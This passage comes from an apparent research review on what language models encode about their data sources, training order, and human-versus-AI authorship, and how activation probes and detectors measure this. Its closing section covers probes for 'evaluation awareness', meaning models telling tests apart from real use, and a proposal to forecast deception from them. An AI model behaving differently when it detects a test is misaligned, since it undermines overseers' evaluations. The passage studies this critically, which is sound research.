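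They also tested whether a linear probe could identify the tag used in an alias's definition from the model's activations while it answered a question about that alias. The probe failed when the definition followed the usual order of tag, alias, name, but succeeded when the order was alias, tag, name. The model favoured the reliable tag in both cases. So a source can influence what a model learns without a linear probe being able to detect that source when the model later uses the information, and an audit that relied on such probes would have missed the influence in the standard version of the experiment.

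The explanation may lie in the training updates rather than in anything the model looks up. After the first stage, a training step on a definition changed the model in a direction more similar to a step on the matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. The effect weakened when the researchers averaged each update over more examples, which fits one theory of why such alignment arises. But performance on everything fell at the same time, so this result is only weak evidence for the theory.

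The researchers reproduced the effect in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and T5, in a tiny transformer trained from scratch on numbers, and in an image network that read grids of handwritten digits. No other group appears to have published a replication. The closest result they cite is by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that a model then answered questions about those documents better. Allen-Zhu and Li defined usefulness by how many documents covered a subject, not by whether the documents were right.

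*Formality is Favored* (2024), a related study, trained models on contradictory biographies of invented people, written in different styles, to see which version they would learn. Formal text had an advantage. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives already trained models conflicting facts attributed to sources such as newspapers, governments and social media. It tests how a model treats a source named in its prompt, not how a model learns to rely on a source during training. All of the tag experiments used artificial data, and it is still unknown whether a model trained on the web learns to discount an unreliable website in this way.

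### When the model learned something

Sources can also differ in when the model was trained on them. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets one after another, with five passes through each. Each dataset consisted of questions and answers about a different set of famous people, again under random aliases. They made all six datasets in the same way, so the order of training was the only systematic difference.

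They then asked the finished model a new kind of question about every alias, such as "What does xyz mean?", and recorded the activations at the last token. They averaged these activations over all the aliases from each stage k to get a centroid, c_k. They then averaged the difference c₁ − c₆ over several runs and prompts to get a direction from the last stage to the first. The six centroids lay along that direction in the exact order of training, and they formed a nearly straight line in a suitable two-dimensional view. The same held in four separate fine-tuning runs, and the lines were roughly parallel.

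This direction separates the first centroid from the last by construction, so only the order of the four in between is informative. All six centroids also fell in order along a direction computed from stages 5 and 6 alone. But the line is a small feature of the activations. A plane fitted to the six centroids captured only 1.13% of the variation among individual activations, and activations from different stages overlapped heavily.

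Linear probes could nevertheless sort individual aliases by training stage. The researchers trained a probe on 80% of the aliases from two stages and tested it on the other 20%, so it could not succeed by memorising aliases. It distinguished stage 1 from stage 6 with over 90% accuracy, but was less accurate on neighbouring stages. Accuracy dropped to 50% when they shuffled the labels, used the model before fine-tuning, or mixed the six datasets from the start. They also found the effect in three sizes of Qwen2.5 and, with about 85% accuracy, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

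The probe may be detecting the model's confidence, which could be higher for what it learned last. To test this, the researchers computed six statistics about the activations for every example, such as their overall size, and seven about the model's output, such as its uncertainty about the next token. They then discarded training examples until early and late aliases had matching combinations of the activation statistics, and did the same separately for the output statistics. At eight of the last ten token positions, probes trained on the matched examples did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size. Matching on the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations lowered performance by a few percentage points at most positions. These measures of confidence therefore explain some of the signal, but not most of it.

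The direction reflects how much the model saw of something as well as how recently it saw it. In the main experiment, every alias appeared equally often, so a difference in frequency can't explain the order. But when the researchers trained on one stage for 15 rounds instead of five, its centroid moved further towards the recent end. They expect that a large enough difference in the amount of training would reverse the order of two stages. A probe could therefore confuse an old but common subject with a new and rare one.

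Retraining on an early dataset moved its centroid to the recent end, as expected. But the old order remained after 30 further rounds of training on all six datasets mixed together, when the model had seen them all equally recently. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling stage 1 from stage 6 had fallen to about 63%, or about 60% in a version with more natural text.

This is a property of the model's history with a subject rather than of the text it is processing, since the questions within each test differed only in the alias. In a further experiment, the researchers included every person in both training stages but used different questions in each. Probes could then identify which stage a particular training question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even that signal.

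The result still matters for probes of provenance because corpora may enter training at different times. If a developer adds a medical corpus in the last month of training, a probe trained to recognise that corpus might partly be detecting recently learned subjects. It would then react to text about those subjects from any source.

The model did not report training stages by itself. After the researchers fine-tuned it to say which of two stages an alias came from, it answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning. This shows that the model can access the information, but not that it uses it outside this task.

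### Web addresses in the training text

Developers can also tell a model the source directly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained the model to predict only the text, not the domain name. For the last 10% of training they left the domain names out so that the model would also work without them.

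A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tasks. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Despite its higher task score, the model trained with addresses had no lower average loss on held-out text.

The finished model also responded to addresses in its prompt. On one test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also worked if they sounded right. This is clear evidence that a model can use a stated source, but it doesn't show that the model infers the source when none is stated, as a probe for provenance would require.

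Stating the source in training can make a model worse at inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. A grammar built each sentence in five steps, and each step followed one of two sets of rules, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The choice of rules represents the source. The researchers trained small transformers on data in which half of the sentences had labels for the first one, the first three or all five choices, and another on data with no labels. They tested all the models without labels.

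Linear probes tried to recover the choices from the activations. After only five tokens, they did clearly better than chance on the model trained without labels, but were near chance on those trained with three or five. By 50 to 100 tokens the difference had mostly disappeared. The models' ability to complete a sentence grammatically followed a similar pattern:

| Labelled choices in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
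|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same sum over sources that describes the best forecast. A model that receives the labels gets plenty of practice at forecasting from a known grammar, but less at working out which grammar it is reading. It therefore benefits from what it learned about each grammar when a long prompt makes the grammar easy to identify, but it is badly prepared to identify the grammar from a short prompt.

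The models' prediction losses differed by no more than 0.0005 at every reported position, including the fifth token. The two models therefore predicted the next token about equally well, but a probe could find the source in one and could hardly find it in the other. This weakens the expectation that a well-trained predictor will track its source.

Results on real text look more favourable. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages with various labels placed before or after the text. With the full web address before the text, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The domain name and the rest of the address each helped on its own, but less than both together. Detailed quality scores also helped, but coarse ones in the same position did not.

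They then probed a middle layer for a document's quality, its topic, and which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. The ordinary model had the lowest accuracy on all three. The models trained with web addresses or with detailed descriptions of topic and format did best on authorship.

This is consistent with the grammar study, because the probes read the activations at a document's 100th token, or at its end if it was shorter, and by that length the grammar models had caught up too. But the improvement is weaker evidence about provenance than it seems. Only the authorship probe concerned where a text came from, and *Guardian* writers may be recognisable by the subjects they cover. The probes were also three-layer neural networks instead of linear classifiers, so they could learn more of the task themselves. In the later layers they identified authors perfectly even without the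 labels, so the labels seem to have made authorship easier to read in the middle layers rather than added information the network lacked.

### Training a model to name its data

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, go further and train a model to state its source on request. Their purpose is practical. If a model gives a dangerous answer, its developers would like to know which dataset to inspect. Each dataset gets its own tag, and the model learns from every example in two forms. In the ordinary form it sees the question and learns the answer. In the other, a special trigger precedes the question, and the tag of the dataset follows the answer. The total loss is

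L = L(answer | question) + β × L(answer, tag | trigger, question),

where β sets how much weight the second form gets. Without the trigger, the model answers normally.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B were fine-tuned on five datasets, which covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests, and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On new questions from the same datasets, the models named the correct dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. A separate classifier with about a billion parameters, which saw only the answers of an ordinary model, was right 98.0% and 98.6% of the time. Choosing the dataset by finding the training answer with the longest matching sequence of words was right about 94% of the time. The datasets are therefore easy to tell apart from the text alone, so a high score is weak evidence of what the model knows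 about its own training.

The paper argues that the model does more than recognise style. For two of the datasets, the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice with a single letter as the answer. The tagging models still did well, while the accuracy of the external methods fell sharply. But the external methods were given only the letter, and the models had the whole question. A fairer comparison would have given the classifier the question as well. In another test, the models gave the right tag for all 576 reworded questions about the invented authors. No other dataset concerned those people, so the models could have chosen the right tag just by recognising the subject.

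In a harder test with narrower sources, each of 199 invented authors had a separate tag. Mo and colleagues found that their models named the right tag more often than the external methods did. They also wrote questions that required facts from two tagged sources. Across ten sampled answers, both correct tags appeared in at least 99.6% of cases, compared with 94.5% to 95.8% for the separate classifier. Wrong tags that appear alongside the right ones do not lower this score, so it probably overstates how useful the list of tags would be to a developer.

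When a prompt contained the trigger and the tag of a dataset to block, the models also refused nearly all questions resembling that dataset and almost no others.

The models lost some general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-8B fell from 58.6% to 52.1% and Qwen-3-8B from 70.1% to 68.7%. The paper calls the scores comparable, which understates Llama's drop. It gives no MMLU score for models fine-tuned on the same data without tags, so the drops may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the tags.

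The method only works for developers who control the training, and Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would scale to millions of overlapping sources. A correct tag also may not identify the dataset that taught the model its answer, because the training rewards the model for naming the dataset that an example belongs to. Llama-3-8B had surely met many common misconceptions before fine-tuning, yet it learned to attribute its answers about them to the fine-tuning data. Testing whether a tag identifies the cause of an answer would require retraining without that dataset to see whether the answer changes, which the paper does not report doing.

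## Human or machine authorship: what models encode and what they say

Ordinary language models never learn to name their sources on request, but anyone can ask one whether a human or an AI wrote a text. This question is a convenient test because researchers know the true answer and the model has the whole text in its prompt. Laubrock asked it of six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and of the assistants their developers had made from them. Linear probes on the same models then measured how much information about authorship their activations contained.

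### Probes against answers

The texts were all in German and came from three collections:

- Chat messages. Students in a psychology course wrote short messages on current topics, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages on the same topics for an imaginary group chat. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words, so length could not give away the author. This left 61 human and 239 machine-written messages.
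- Newspaper segments. These were 38 passages by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4, from 14 articles.
- Textbook summaries. For each of 119 chapters in biology, psychology and business textbooks, there was the printed summary and one by ChatGPT.

Nobody had published the students' messages, so no model can have memorised them.

Each prompt asked for a one-word answer, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Instead of counting answers, Laubrock calculated how strongly the model leaned towards one of them:

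score = log P("KI") − log P("Mensch").

The score is an average over two prompts that named the options in opposite orders. As before, d′ is positive if machine-written texts tend to score higher.

| d′ | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of base models (range) | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
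| Answers of finished assistants, same prompt (range) | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes used activations from the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through each network. They did well on all three collections, but so did classifiers that used only the text. One based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages and an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. Even a probe on the averaged input embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chat messages. The probe scores are therefore not evidence that the models compute anything special about authorship.

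The answers reflected little of this information. Most of the scores were near zero or negative, and the assistant version of Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. In a separate experiment, people did much better on the chat messages, with an AUROC of 0.82.

A negative d′ means that human texts shifted the model's preference further towards "KI" than machine-written texts did. It does not mean that the model gave many wrong answers, because the preference could shift without changing the answer. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

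Laubrock looked for the reason in 34 measurable properties of the chat messages. Most of the assistants treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI. But the machine-written messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. The assistants seem to have applied a stereotype of AI writing that did not fit a group chat.

### What post-training changed

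To see the effect of this later training, called *post-training*, Laubrock compared each family's base model and assistant on identical prompts. The assistant did worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. On average across the six model families, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would take a model from guessing, an AUROC of 0.5, to about 0.4.

The average depended less on the prompt's wording than the individual results did. It was −0.29 across three wordings, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three. Where developers had released intermediate versions of their models, most of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages added little.

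To test whether the assistants just needed to learn what AI text looks like in a given collection, Laubrock placed up to 16 correctly labelled examples before each text. Sixteen examples clearly helped in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. But the assistant still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons with 16 examples.

Post-training also changed how the models responded to background information. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI, and others that 80% did. For an observer who combines this with the evidence in the text, the log-odds for AI should shift by

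ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats,

whatever the text. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats on average. Five of the six assistants shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The assistants gave more extreme scores in general, which accounts for part of this, and the size of the shift also depended on which share the sentence named first. Still, a researcher who asks an assistant where a text came from may be measuring what the prompt hints at as much as what the model gathered from the text.

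### Swapping layers and activations

Post-training could have made the answers worse by changing how the model represents the text or how it turns that representation into an answer. Laubrock tried to distinguish these explanations with two kinds of transplant, both using OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released a version of each made right after supervised fine-tuning.

*Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. This works because the fine-tuned version started from the base model's weights, so its layers still fit. On the textbook summaries, the mixtures gave these values of d′:

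| | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, rest fine-tuned | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
| Lower layers fine-tuned, rest from base | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |

The lower layers determined the result, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the last step, in which the answer forms. The evidence is a little messy because some mixtures fell outside the range of the two original models. For example, Apertus with eight fine-tuned lower layers did much worse than either. On the chat messages, using the base model's lower layers again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but producing the effect took 16 fine-tuned layers.

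*Activation patching* keeps the weights and swaps activations at chosen positions in the prompt. Laubrock ran one version of the model on a prompt, stored its activations after layer 16 of 32, and inserted some of them into the other version as it processed the same prompt. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the base Apertus model left the base model's d′ at 0.43. Inserting those for the question and answer cue after the text lowered it to −0.42. Inserting the base model's activations for the question and answer cue into the fine-tuned model raised the fine-tuned model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, while inserting those for the text did not help. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

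The two results are compatible because the lower layers process the question as well as the text. By the middle of the network, the effect of fine-tuning is in the activations that carry information from the text to the answer.

In Apertus, swapping the text's own representation also had an effect at layers below 14, where it transferred up to 64% of the difference between the versions, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap. In OLMo 2, it transferred nothing at any layer. So the claim that post-training leaves the representation of a text unchanged and changes only how the model uses it is roughly right for OLMo 2 but too strong for Apertus.

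Probe results were similar in all six families. When a probe trained on one version was applied to the other version's activations for the text, its d′ hardly fell. At the last position of the prompt, it fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For the newspaper and textbook texts, most of the probes were at the highest score the test could measure, so a change could have gone undetected.

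### Teaching a model which answer to give

The decline may have occurred because fine-tuning data contain no examples of this judgment. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Fine-tuning had fixed this model's answers about negated statements and worsened its average on authorship, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

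A training experiment tested the idea more directly. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgments about German news texts. In one condition the added labels were correct. In another they were random, and in a third they marked the more formal texts as machine-written, whoever had written them. These are the resulting values of d′ for the models' answers:

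| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | "Formal means AI" | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on news and also helped with textbook summaries by a different generator. Training on an unrelated judgment in the same format did not, so practice at giving one-word answers can't explain the improvement. Probes at the text positions transferred almost without loss between the base model and the fine-tuned models, so a small amount of training had evidently connected the answer to information the base model already encoded.

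But the same correct labels made the answers about chat messages *worse* than guessing.

The experiment does not explain the decline in the released version of OLMo 2. The 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it, and Laubrock used about 2% of the original data and a lighter form of fine-tuning.

### No single direction for "written by AI"

The reversal on the chats came from probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments and applied unchanged to the chat messages. These probes put the chats in the wrong order, with a median d′ of −0.46 for the Gemma models and −0.48 for Qwen3. Probes trained on the chats ordered the news segments correctly but weakly, with median d′ between 0.37 and 0.87.

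This reversal comes from the texts themselves. Classifiers that used only words or short runs of characters, trained on the news texts from the fine-tuning experiment, also rated the students' chat messages as more machine-like than the machine-written ones (d′ of −0.53 and −0.55). The features that distinguished GPT-5.4's articles from a journalist's were, on balance, more common in the students' messages.

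To check whether the fine-tuned model had learned to rely on this news signal, Laubrock scored each chat message with a probe trained on news in the base model, then compared the scores with the fine-tuned model's answers. The rank correlation was 0.68 after training with correct news labels and 0.04 after training with random labels. The correlation with correct labels was still 0.63 after accounting for the word-based classifier's scores, so the answers seem to follow the base model's representation of the news signal more closely than they follow surface wording.

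These data therefore show no single direction in activation space for "written by AI". A probe trained on one genre learns what distinguishes particular generators from particular human writers in that genre. Such cues can be unreliable across genres. By one measure of formality, the machine-written texts were less formal than the human ones in the chats and newspaper segments but more formal in the textbook summaries, so a detector based on formality would fail on at least one collection. Formality cannot explain the reversal between news and chats, though, because the machine-written texts were less formal in both.

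The result comes from three German collections, one of them based on only 14 articles. A probe trained on several genres at once might still find something the genres share, which people who build detectors of machine-written text need.

### How a detector uses activations

A detector does not have to ask a model anything. In *RepreGuard* (2025), researchers run texts through a frozen language model, the *observer*, and classify them by its activations. The observer need not be the model that wrote them. The method has five steps:

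1. Collect pairs of human and machine-written texts, 512 in the main experiments, and record the observer's activations at every layer. Tokens near the end of a text are the most useful, because their activations draw on everything before them.
2. At each layer, subtract the activations for the human text from those for its machine-written partner.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the direction P_l along which these differences vary most at layer l.
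4. Score a new text by projecting each token's activations onto these directions, then averaging over the L layers and n tokens: score = (1/n) Σ_j (1/L) Σ_l h_l(t_j) · P_l.
5. Choose the threshold that gives the largest difference between the share of machine-written training texts caught and the share of human ones wrongly flagged.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the observer, human texts mostly scored between −2 and 2, and machine-written texts between 0 and 8. The activations for the two kinds of text looked similar for about the first 20 tokens and then diverged. This may partly explain why Laubrock's 25-word chats were harder than longer texts.

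The paper reports an average AUROC of 96.3% on text from the generators used in training and 93.5% on text from others, where guessing would score 50%. These figures are probably not AUROCs in the usual sense. Binoculars, one of the rival methods, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. It needs no training, so it ranks texts in the same order, and should have the same AUROC, whichever training data researchers use to set its threshold. Yet its reported AUROC on text by Claude runs from 57.5% to 73.9% depending on that data. This would happen if the researchers had applied the threshold first and calculated the AUROC from the yes-or-no results. The number would then be the average of the share of machine-written texts caught and the share of human texts cleared, and it would understate how well the scores rank the texts.

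Two detectors from 2026 build on the same idea. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, change the observer while it reads. They add a vector v to its activations at a middle layer and let the change pass through the remaining layers. They then average the activations from the last layers and scale the result to length one, which gives a list of numbers f for each text. Training adjusts v so that human and machine-written texts move further apart, and the score is

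(μ_AI − μ_human) · f,

where each μ is the average direction of one class.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, also speak of steering vectors, but don't steer anything. They fit a logistic probe at each layer and measure the cosine of the angle between its direction v_l and the text's average activations a_l:

s_l = (a_l · v_l) / ‖a_l‖, with v_l scaled to length one.

This leaves one number per layer, and a second logistic classifier combines them.

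### New generators, genres and paraphrases

All three detectors were tested on a benchmark of scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews, with machine-written versions by four models from 2022 and 2023. Liang and Li ran their own detector and *RepreGuard* under the same conditions, training on text from one generator and testing on text from another. The lowest AUROC was 98.3% for their detector and 95.1% for *RepreGuard*. With the threshold set so that 1% of human texts were wrongly flagged, their detector caught at least 83% of machine-written texts and *RepreGuard* at least 70%.

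Generalizing to a new genre is harder. *RepreGuard* trained on three genres, tested on the fourth, and reported an average AUROC of 91.6%. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained on a single genre and tested on each of the others. Their AUROC ranged from 81.8% to 99.4% with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the observer, and from 94.0% to 99.8% with the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base. These figures don't show which detector is better, because the amount of training data differed and the *RepreGuard* figure probably has the threshold problem described above.

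The order of the texts reversed with Laubrock's chats but not in any of these transfers. This may be because the same four generators wrote the machine text in every genre, so patterns in their writing could carry over. Laubrock's chat generators also had instructions to sound spontaneous, and in some versions to copy a particular student's style.

Transfer between genres depended heavily on how the direction was found. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva replaced their logistic probes with differences of means or principal components, the worst transfers often fell close to guessing. Their direct comparison with *RepreGuard* is less informative because they used GPT-Neo-2.7B as the observer. They found the detector near chance, but *RepreGuard* reports 49.7% with that model and 94.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC of Liang and Li's detector also varied with the observer, from 99.6% with Llama-3.1-8B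 to 82.4% with GPT-Neo-2.7B and 68.5% with a version of Mistral-7B. A low score with one observer is therefore weak evidence that a text carries no trace of its author.

Rewriting a machine-written text weakens the traces without making a human its author. Liang and Li tested three ways of doing this:

| Rewriting | *RepreGuard*: AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Liang and Li: AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
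|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 85.3% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Paraphrasing program | 94.2% | 73.7% | 98.7% | 84.9% |
| Translation into another language and back | 91.7% | 45.3% | 93.5% | 67.3% |
| Polishing | 83.9% | 10.5% | 82.1% | 23.6% |

After polishing, both detectors still ranked texts far better than chance, but they missed more than three quarters of the machine-written ones at a strict threshold. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva report better results on paraphrased text after training on other kinds of altered text. Their F1 scores were between 96.0 and 98.9, where F1 combines the share of machine-written texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were machine-written. Because they used a different measure and training set, we can't conclude that their detector would beat Liang and Li's on polished text.

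Liang and Li also give a guarantee about false alarms. They set the threshold on n human texts to reach a target rate α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate then differs from α by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n) + 1/n.

With 1,000 human texts and δ = 0.05, this comes to 4.4 percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees only that the true rate is below about 5.4%. The real error may be much smaller. The guarantee also covers only new human texts of the same kind as the 1,000, and Laubrock's reversal shows how much the kind of text can matter.

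Vishnyakov and Gaintseva argue that activations add something that one couldn't get from the text directly. On the main benchmark, their activation-based detector had an AUROC close to 100%, while a classifier using counts of stylistic features, such as dashes, formal connectives and casual phrases, reached 88–91%. However, a hand-picked list of features is an easy baseline to beat. RoBERTa-Base, a small language model trained directly on the labelled texts, was also close to 100% in most of those tests.

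The case for activations is stronger when a detector is tested on a different genre from the one it was trained on. Averaged over the 12 transfers between genres, the F1 score was about 87 for Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's detector and 77 for RoBERTa-Base. A frozen model trained on a great deal of text may offer features that depend less on the detector's training genre, although some of these features correspond to ordinary words. When the researchers translated their directions back into vocabulary, "utilizing" and "endeavors" appeared on the machine side for all four observers. Words such as "anyway" and "basically" were typical of the human side.

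### Does a model recognise its own writing?

A pilot study by Laubrock tested four commercial models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had also written the study's AI chat messages. With each of five prompts asking whether a human or an AI had written a message, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

Laubrock cites earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), who reported finding a direction in a model's activations that tracked whether the model had written a text. Steering along this direction changed what the model claimed to have written. They also found that post-training gave the model the ability to recognise its own text, whereas Laubrock found that it made judgments about AI authorship worse. Laubrock suggests that the two tasks may respond differently to post-training.

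In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on the model's activations instead of using its answers. They had four language models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then compared these summaries with the BBC's own, using 8,192 articles in total. For each summary, they averaged the activations from one layer near the middle of the model that had written the machine version, and gave the average to the classifier.

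Their baseline was *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text of T tokens is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens)).

One would expect a model to find its own summaries less surprising than human ones. The table gives the AUROC for both methods, with and without the article and instructions that had produced the summary:

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
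|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

Perplexity works when the prompt is included because the model can then calculate how likely it was to write that summary of that article. Without the article, names and events are hard to predict whoever wrote the summary, and perplexity is useless for the Llama models. For Ministral the result is reversed, with human summaries having lower perplexity than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral's training data may have included some of the BBC text.

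The activation scores are impressive for such short texts, but they don't establish that a model recognises *itself*, because the alternative was always a human summary. A classifier that detects machine writing in general could also succeed. The classifier did about equally well at nearly every layer after the first, which suggests that the relevant differences are easy to pick up early, as they were for Laubrock's probe on the input embeddings. A stricter test would compare a model's summaries with those of other models. These should differ detectably, since Suzuki and colleagues could distinguish the outputs of models that differed only in their random seed.

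Ardoin and colleagues came closer to such a test by running two copies of the same model and adding a different random vector to each copy's activations while it wrote. They then trained another classifier to identify which copy had written each text, using the model's activations as it read the texts back. On recent news topics, the classifier's F1 score was 99.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8 for Llama-3.2-1B. A model's activations as it reads a text can therefore reveal small differences in how the text was produced. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples from both copies, which the model never had.

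That is probably the main reason the results on self-recognition differ so much. A trained classifier learns from labels which features to use and whether each one indicates human or AI authorship. A model asked about authorship has to rely on whatever its training taught it about how AI text looks, which can mislead it when the text is a casual message. (A model's internal representation of who is speaking in a conversation also seems to follow style more than the labels on each turn.) The question matters too, because "Did an AI write this?" and "Did you write this?" call for different comparisons, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other.

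A model's labels can also understate how well it distinguishes machine text from human text, because they depend on its threshold for saying "AI". In Laubrock's pilot, the models rated their confidence as well. Claude Opus 4.6 called almost everything human, but its ratings tended to rank machine-written messages as more likely to be AI than human ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 to 0.73. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.20 to 0.34, which means it tended to rank the human messages as more likely to be AI, so moving its threshold would not have helped.

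## Test or ordinary use: probes of open language models

Human and machine texts differ in their words, so a probe for authorship can use those differences. Test prompts usually differ from ordinary requests too, though the two can be identical. Since 2025, researchers have looked for this difference in the activations of open language models. They have mostly studied released models with no special training to recognise tests, though some researchers have built models for that purpose.

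### From paired prompts to a probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built the probe that most later studies copied. They started with 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the choices Yes and No. They ran each question twice through Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, once with the letter for "Yes" filled in as the model's answer and once with the letter for "No". The two inputs differed only in that letter, and the researchers made A and B stand for "Yes" equally often.

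At each of the model's 80 layers, they made a difference-of-means probe v by subtracting the average activations at the "No" answers from those at the "Yes" answers. To score a new prompt of T tokens, they projected the activations a_t of every token onto this direction and took the average:

score = (1/T) Σ_t a_t · v / ‖v‖.

The probe needs no labelled test prompts, so it can't memorise the layout of one benchmark. But a direction found at an answer letter may mean something else when averaged over a whole prompt.

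Nguyen and colleagues tried the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of the prompts are labeled "testing" and half "deployment", meaning ordinary use. The probe did best at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. A classifier based on words would have been a harder baseline to beat.

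The score is also partly due to selection, because the researchers picked layer 23 for its performance on SAD and tried the random direction only at that layer. A more serious concern is that a probe they built from true-or-false questions about general facts, unrelated to tests, reached 0.795 on the same prompts. In the published examples of the 203 questions, "Yes" always means "I am being tested", so the direction may partly reflect the difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

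*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used another set of 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair give the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe reads only the last token of a prompt.

### Does the signal grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the 203 questions and SAD to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the score

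max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

and reported that it follows a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a fixed factor multiplies the score by a fixed factor. They suggest using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models. The score cannot exceed 0.5, so the law would have to break down at some size, and a probe score doesn't measure deception in any case.

The evidence for the law is thin within each model family. Chaudhary and colleagues list five sizes of Gemma 3, but only two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. They left Qwen out of the main analysis, citing reports that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data. Qwen was also the family whose score did not grow with size. For GPT-OSS-20B, the peak depended heavily on the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is in a conversation.

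In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (June 2026), Manek repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family, including six of Qwen 2.5. Depth in this table runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The final column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

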